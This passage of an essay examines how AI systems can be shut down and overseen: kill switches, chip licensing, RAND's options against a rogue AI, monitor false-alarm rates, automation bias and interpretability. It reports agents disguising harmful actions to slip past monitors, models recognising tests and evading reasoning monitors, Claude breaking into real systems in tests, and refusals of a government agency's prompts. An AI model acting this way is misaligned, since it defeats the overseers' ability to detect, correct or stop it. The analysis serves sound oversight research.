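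The California court later accepted this account as undisputed. It added that a deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic cannot send it a small update as a company might with ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests.

The contract gave Anthropic some authority over two uses of Claude, but the Department and its contractors had the logins and the logs. In Hohfeld's terms, users of the model had a duty to respect the two prohibitions, but Anthropic could not detect or stop a breach.

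The contract could still have affected an operation if the Department chose to obey it. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer who wanted an exception would have had to wait for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone, just as the payment engineer had to wait while the finance director's phone was off. The software would not have stopped the officer from going ahead, but the government had reason to object to a rule that it would have to break in an emergency.

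### Influence through training and new versions

In its brief, however, Anthropic says it can influence how its models operate for the Department "only prior to operational deployment". The government came to rely on this earlier influence, because a developer that cannot log in to a model has still trained it, and the effects of training stay in the weights after deployment.

A supplier's earlier choices can obstruct a customer without anyone intervening at the time. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign of malice or negligence.

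By the summer, the government had retreated from its claim about backdoor access. Fortune (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them. If the lawyers are right, testing a new version before installing it gives the Department less protection than Anthropic suggested.

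Judge Rita Lin of the California court rejected the government's case on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin found the distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism, and ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company due process. She also held that the designation violated the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

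The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas had signalled the reasoning at oral argument in May, when he said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current Claude or the one the military would need three months later, since AI would by then be "totally different" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

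On 25 September Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation by two votes to one. They read the Act as covering anyone who might "manipulate" how a product is built or works in order to stop it functioning, whether or not that person means harm. Bot Mutiny quotes their view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training, and that the Department cannot rely on models that stay "trapped in amber".

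The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In its view, the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI regulation. Any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change the Secretary's mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that the word covers only intentional subversion and deception. A contractor that openly enforces limits on its product does neither. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

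Anthropic has the stronger argument about access after deployment, since the government produced no evidence that the company has a technical route into the running model. Anthropic's influence over future versions is a more serious concern, because an army that depends on a supplier for a new model every few months has reason to care what the supplier is willing to build. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can count on when they plan. The Department can decline to install a version it dislikes, but it must then rely on an ageing one.

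Every developer has the same influence, however. OpenAI also trains the models it supplies, and the Department can see no further into them than into Anthropic's. The majority's reasoning therefore explains why the military might want a more compliant supplier, but not why Anthropic would be more likely than its rivals to tamper with a model. Anthropic argues in its brief that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. This argument counts against the charge of sabotage, but it is weaker against the majority's reading, under which motive does not matter.

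Both rulings stand, so one designation is void and the other remains in force. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

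### Legal and operational sovereignty

In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), the engineer Sergio Cruzes draws a more general distinction between legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which concerns what an operator can actually do. An operator has operational sovereignty if it can see a system's state, decide what to do in local conditions, check the decision and carry it out.

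Anthropic owned Claude and set the terms of its use, but could not observe or act on the military's copy. Owning the hardware does not guarantee operational access either. A city might own a data centre but need a contractor's account to read the power meters or shut down a row of servers. If the contract lapses or the contractor cannot be reached, the city cannot operate the machines.

Cruzes treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which depends on the parts of a system an operator controls locally and the outside dependencies it accepts. A region with enough power and cooling to run routine batch jobs, but not to train large models, has only partial sovereignty over AI. The Pentagon was in a similar position, except that it lacked the next model rather than the electricity, cooling and networks that mainly concern Cruzes. His paper is an engineering survey and does not test the distinction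 on disputes between customers and suppliers.

As a remedy, Cruzes wants operators to collect continuous measurements from their data centres, networks and energy systems, and to let AI agents make decisions and coordinate actions across all three. A simulation of the infrastructure would check each action before it took effect. Operators could respond faster, but the agents would need credentials for the power supply and the cooling, which raises the problem of exclusive access again. The simulation might catch a harmful command, but it would not ensure that the operator can lock the agents out. To do so, the operator needs an account that can revoke the agents' permissions and that no agent can use or remove.

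## Physical capacity to make a stop take effect

When an engineer enters a stop command, a management program passes it to the servers that run the AI system. Physical capacity determines whether anything then stops. A full stop can take five steps: ending the process, cutting its network connections, powering down the hardware, finding other copies of the weights, and undoing what the system has already done. One organisation can often do the first two alone but tends to need outside help with the rest.

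### From the console to the hardware

To end a process, the management program needs an accurate list of the machines running that process. In the payment example, an overlooked second copy and an automatic restart each defeated the attempt to end it. Large systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs to carry on. Salesforce says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though the tool can block only credentials it has on record.

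A developer can be able to shut down a model worldwide within hours yet unable to block only a particular group of users. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter from the US Commerce Department that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

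The speed was partly due to who the sender was. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

If a process does not end, staff can isolate its server by changing the firewall rules or unplugging a cable. The model may keep computing, but it can no longer send instructions to a bank or copy files elsewhere. Staff need to know every connection the server has, including any separate maintenance line. Isolation does not affect jobs the agent has already handed to an outside service. It can also cut off the engineers' own remote access, in which case somebody has to be in the building.

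Cutting the power stops the computation whatever the software does. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep servers running when the grid fails, so the operator has to shut those off too. A company that rents its servers must ask the cloud provider to cut the power, and other customers may have work on the same machines. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, argues that people should keep some power switches for AI chips out of reach of any software. AI is code on chips that it does not inherently control, so people who physically manage the electricity can keep control of the AI. A manual switch works only if someone can reach it, and Tao concedes that the proposal would be extremely hard to enforce because so many people use AI, their motives differ so much and AI is becoming so persuasive.

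Powering down one cluster leaves copies of the weights elsewhere. Tao describes the erasure of all copies as the AI equivalent of human death. To erase them all, a developer would need a record of every backup, test server and customer installation, and that record would not include stolen copies. A stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, so a shutdown at least gives the developer time to look for other copies.

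The last step, undoing the effects, requires a record of what the system did and the cooperation of whoever received the results. A customer can restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can recall a trade secret that an agent has emailed to a competitor. Cutting the power can make this step harder because it destroys any records that exist only in a machine's working memory.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require developers to keep a shutdown capability, covers several of these steps. A developer would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After an emergency order, it would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then verify the stop through an audit, operating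 data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. That check could expose a false report of success like the one the valve light gave at Three Mile Island.

The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But such an order requires an incident outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

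### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because they ran as a hosted service. The Beijing company Moonshot AI gave up that ability for Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model requires specialised chips with at least that much combined memory, but people can rent them.

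Moonshot can still close its hosted service, remove its download page and change the licence terms for later releases. None of this deletes files from other people's disks or ends processes on their servers. Users can also pass copies to one another, so the company cannot know how many exist.

Moonshot therefore had to limit misuse before it released the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model scored only 33 per cent, so the public still received a much more capable hacking tool. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nevertheless finds the company's frank account of this work unusual for a product launch. Anyone with suitable data and hardware can train the model further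 to try to restore the missing skills, so the reduction may not last in every copy.

Legal controls have the same limit. The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list, but President Trump soon rescinded the rule. Such a rule can prevent a company from publishing weights, but it cannot retrieve them afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act would also have little effect on downloaded copies, though it requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when deciding which systems to cover.

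For some users, this permanence is an advantage. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working on 12 June, when Anthropic's customers lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

### Controls built into chips

Even a published model needs hardware, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* points out that the United States already uses this position to limit China's supply. Several proposals would go further and build controls into the chips themselves. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence. An academic proposal from the same year, which Slashdot quotes, would have a regulator renew the licences and the chip producer administer them. Such a licence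 could work as follows:

1. The producer gives each chip an identity and a public key, a number that can check a digital signature but cannot create one.
2. If the regulator approves, the producer uses a matching private key to sign a short file that names the chip, its permitted uses and an expiry date.
3. A small extra processor on the chip checks the signature and the date.
4. If the licence is false or out of date, the chip stops or runs more slowly.

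The regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence, which makes this method a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. No order has to reach the machine, so the method could work against an owner who ignores instructions or a program that blocks them. If licences last 30 days, the chip may take up to 30 days to stop. One-hour licences would stop it much sooner, but if the licensing service failed for an hour, every chip that relies on it could halt. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

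Location checks have a different purpose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want chips to support geolocation so that governments can account for them and detect smuggling. In one possible design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

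distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near its approved data centre, but it cannot find a chip that has gone missing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat adding geolocation as a well-defined technical task. They consider it much harder to enforce export controls and to verify that owners have retired old chips.

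Usage checks could record how much computing a chip has done or how many other chips it works with, which would help reveal a large training run. They would be less useful for judging what a model is doing, since a hospital and a hacker can use similar calculations.

Critics raise three main problems with these controls, the first of which is tampering. An owner has the chip for years and can try to remove the extra processor or feed it false data. According to HotHardware, though, a modified chip could disable itself. Axios reports that CNAS accepts that existing versions of the technology need hardening against sophisticated attacks. CNAS also says that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips have the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would keep running, but they will matter less as newer ones replace them.

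A central means of disabling chips would also be valuable to an attacker. The academic proposal warns that criminals could target a badly designed switch, and the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues more broadly that kill switches would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Designers could divide the signing key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to steal from more than one. They could also make unlicensed chips slow down instead of stopping, which would limit the damage from an attack but also weaken a legitimate stop.

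The last objection concerns the power that control over chip licences would give officials. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The June order is a reason to take this warning seriously. Government officials believed that a tester had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help users build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Officials needed Anthropic to carry out that order, but with control over chip licences they could have stopped the models without the company's help.

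Supporters can answer that several bodies should have to approve a stop, and that the affected company should be able to appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider and receive an answer within five days, or go to the D.C. Circuit, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This protects a company better against a long mistaken shutdown than against a short one. These replies are more persuasive for planned control over large training runs than for emergencies, because approval by several bodies takes time.

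The chip licence was still a proposal when Axios described it in September 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose duties on companies that operate AI systems, but it would not require controls in chips.

### RAND's analysis of last-resort options

If an AI system had already spread across the world, ordinary shutdown procedures might not reach every copy. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes the AI threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, and considers only methods that could have global reach and that one country could use alone at short notice.

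| Option | Estimated effect on the AI | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Highly uncertain; might damage its chips or cut their power | Severe damage to power, communications and computing; risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutdown of the internet | Might slow its spread and coordination, but would not remove it | Disruption to finance, public safety, transport, industry and the military |
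| Specialised AI tools that compete with it or delete it | Speculative, though relatively more promising | Less direct damage, but the tools could themselves escape control |

A pulse damages electronics by creating high voltages in wires and other conductors. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field tenfold, and many data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would therefore take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

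Other nuclear powers could mistake those explosions for a first strike. Vermeer also points out that an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover, while people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. He doubts that all the conditions for success could be met. He expects cutting power to a particular data centre or region would be a better option when responders know their target.

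He considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is for the largest network providers to withdraw the routing information that tells traffic where to go. The US government would need to control nearly all of these providers at once, and most are probably outside the country. Another is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's root servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the address records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

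Physical disconnection would be harder still. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. After any of these shutdowns, responders would still have to remove the AI, and coordinate that work without the internet.

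The AI tools would come in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer AI could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But the hunter/killer AI would need enough independence to defeat the rogue AI, so people might be unable to control it. A kill switch inside the digital vermin could also be a weakness, since the rogue AI might learn to use it.

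Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should plan joint responses in advance and focus on prevention. His estimates come from published research and reasoning about each method, because nobody can test a global electromagnetic pulse or internet shutdown beforehand. The analysis deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating a network, so it is not evidence that these would fail before an AI has spread.

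### Dependence and the cost of stopping

Even a switch that works may be too costly to use. A simple decision rule shows why. If p is the probability that a suspected fault is real, H is the harm that a stop would prevent and C is the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

Suppose a faulty payment agent could lose a company €200,000, and a day without the agent would cost €20,000 in penalties and overtime. The engineer should stop it if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of a fault. If trained clerks can pay the urgent invoices by hand, a stop costs only €4,000 and the threshold falls to 2 per cent. A company without those clerks can pause the agent just as easily, but has more reason to hesitate. If a hospital or power grid cannot operate without its AI system, stopping the system may do so much damage that nobody does it until the harm from leaving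 it running is obvious.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June partly illustrates this dependence. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and cut off businesses, developers and subscribers around the world. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about servers, had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at the task. The AI Kill Switch Act lists reverting to an earlier version as one way to keep dependent operations running, but this case shows that an older model is not always good enough. Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

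These reports show that people lost work, but not how much, or whether any essential service failed. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. The government also had an interest in a quick settlement because, as Rozenshtein explains, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The potential harm from stopping therefore put pressure on the government as well as on the party that obeyed its order. The Pentagon faced a similar difficulty when it excluded Anthropic but required up to six more months of service.

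Dependence can also build up across organisations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that if essential institutions share the same models or infrastructure, they may fail together. A deliberate stop could also disable them together. A hospital whose backup system uses the same model as its main system has no backup when the developer withdraws that model. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how common such arrangements are.

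Exercises can reveal some of these problems in advance. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying who was responsible would be a central need. Such discussion exercises test decisions but do not involve turning anything off. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a witness described an off-switch for AI development as a technical, institutional and legal capability that countries have to build before they need it.

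A company can test its own capacity more directly by switching off an agent during working hours and running the service without it. It should measure how long it takes to stop every copy, which tasks fail, how much work staff can do by hand and how long a safe restart takes. The test needs repeating because staff forget manual procedures and new systems come to rely on the agent.

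## Understanding what the system is doing

A company that has tested its shutdown procedure still has to know when to use it. Whoever oversees an AI system needs to know what the system is doing, why, and what effect an intervention would have. In the payment example, the engineer could compare account numbers to see what the agent was doing, but she couldn't tell why, because a forged invoice or a flaw in the agent could have produced similar transfers. She also had to predict the effect of each order she might give.

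An overseer can have just part of this knowledge. If the engineer knows only that money is going to strangers, she has reason to pause the agent, but she cannot repair the fault until she finds the cause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and access to the servers, but one of their attempts to fix the fault made it worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, reconstructed the events in its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

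Knight used an automatic router to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

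In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

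Senior staff could see large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their risk screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC's order does not record the team's reasoning, but the fault had appeared on the new code's first day of use, and reverting to an earlier version is a common fix. Removing the new code made the problem worse, because customers' orders still carried the flag, and without that code the flag switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too.

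Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting would have meant turning customers away, but Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

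When a fault is spreading faster than anyone can diagnose it, stopping the whole system is usually safer than a repair, because the effect of a stop depends less on what caused the fault. Someone must still work out in advance what a stop would do, for example to half-finished transfers.

### Why most alarms are false

Knight's fault was large enough to show up on a screen, but an AI agent's harmful actions may be rare and look much like its ordinary work. Companies therefore use automatic monitors to flag suspicious actions for people to review.

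Suppose a company's agents take one million actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

flags = (0.95 × 100) + (0.01 × 999,900) = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

Fewer than one in 100 of the monitor's flags marks a harmful action, even though the monitor classifies 99 per cent of all actions correctly, because harmless actions are so much more common. At five minutes a flag, one person would need about 840 hours to review them all, or roughly five months of full-time work.

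If the company can review only 1,000 flags and picks them at random, it will find about nine of the 95 flagged harmful actions. It can find many more if the monitor gives each flag a suspicion score and staff start with the highest. The benefit depends on how well the score separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

| How staff choose 1,000 flags | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|
| At random | About 9 |
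| By a score that puts 60% of the real flags in the top 1,000 | 57 |
| By a score that puts 90% of the real flags in the top 1,000 | About 86 |
| By a perfect score | 95 |

Without ranking, staff would have to review about 6,000 flags to find 57 harmful actions. But if an agent makes its harmful actions look routine, they may rank near the bottom of the list, and a review of the top 1,000 flags could then find fewer than nine harmful actions. Staff should therefore also check some low-ranked flags at random. They will still miss the five harmful actions that the monitor never flagged, which are among nearly 990,000 other actions.

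Another option is a monitor that flags fewer harmless actions. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of them and still caught 95 harmful actions, staff would have about 1,095 flags and could review nearly all of them. In practice, raising the threshold for suspicion usually makes the monitor miss more harmful actions too.

Anthropic faced a much larger version of this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, or records of model runs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 70 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude do the second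 review. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

The search was so wide because an earlier one had missed an incident. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for outside evaluators, staff found another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Even a very accurate monitor would have missed this incident if it had not been given those transcripts.

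Monitors can also have faults. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). The gap led the company to revise an earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological misuse.

### How well people review AI output

The alarm calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one. Experiments on people who receive AI advice suggest that they often do not, especially when the AI confidently recommends the wrong answer.

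*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73 per cent in the group with planted errors, so erroneous recommendations lowered accuracy despite the training. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial does not show how well the doctors would have done without any.

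Experience seems to help reviewers catch an AI system's errors, but even the most experienced can miss more than half of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly and the most experienced group 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the least experienced group's score fell to 20 per cent and the most experienced group's to 46 per cent.

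Adding a human reviewer can make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Results improved when people were better than the AI at the task and got worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it when it was right. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, draws attention to the choice of comparison, since a team can beat an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone.

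However, average accuracy is a poor guide to a safety reviewer's value. A reviewer who blocks ten correct payments and one disastrous one may lower the average and still save the company a lot of money.

These experiments concern single answers, which are easier to check than an agent's long series of actions. Someone reviewing an agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it used and its written reasoning, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests do not cover the fault.

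Faas and colleagues report that participants in the grading workshops described earlier also preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, instead of checking everything. This is a human version of ranking flags by suspicion, and it requires some knowledge of the AI's weaknesses.

### Whether using agents erodes the skills oversight needs

Reviewers may also get worse with time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them the rare failures that demand the most skill.

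When an agent asks its user to approve one step after another, nearly all of them harmless, the user stops reading the requests carefully. The user also does less of the underlying work and loses touch with it, and newcomers may never learn it. When a serious fault occurs, the person in charge lacks both a clear picture of the situation and the expertise to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals will favour such plans over ones that invite scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers measure approval when the real aim is a correct action that somebody has checked. The effect is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it in a deployed system.

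The evidence for a loss of skill is suggestive. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

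Mitchell and colleagues also cite users' reports that their attention has declined, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither directly tests people who supervise agents. Hill makes a similar point about a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. This association does not establish that AI caused a decline.

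A school experiment suggests that the loss of skill depends on how a tool works. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it than students who had practised without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and they scored about the same as the students without AI. These findings may not apply to engineers who already know their job, since the students were still learning algebra.

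Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it does not rule out that people get better at it with practice.

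A company can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors without settling the general question. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many the reviewer catches. If staff catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 70 per cent. At that rate, they would stop about 40 of the 57 harmful actions that a ranked review shows them in the alarm example. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and employees may reasonably dislike a test that their manager could use against them. But the test gives the company early warning that reviewers are missing errors, so it can offer breaks, a change of shift or regular practice without the agent.

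### Written reasoning, internal activity and recognised tests

People can try to learn why an AI model did something by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. They can also inspect its activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, which interpretability research tries to interpret. Both methods have limits, and reading the chain of thought is becoming less informative.

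In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities. Its main aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting harmful intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

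One reason for the change is that models depend less on written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can reason silently, a person who reads its chain of thought can be less sure that it contains the real reason for an action, though the model is not necessarily hiding anything.

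Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Partial understanding may be enough for many decisions. For example, an overseer does not need a complete theory of how an agent works to tell whether it is concealing a failed task.

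A model's ability to recognize tests also limits understanding, because evaluators can observe exactly what the model does in a test and still be unable to tell how it would behave elsewhere. The Apollo Research testers had this problem with Claude 4.6. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

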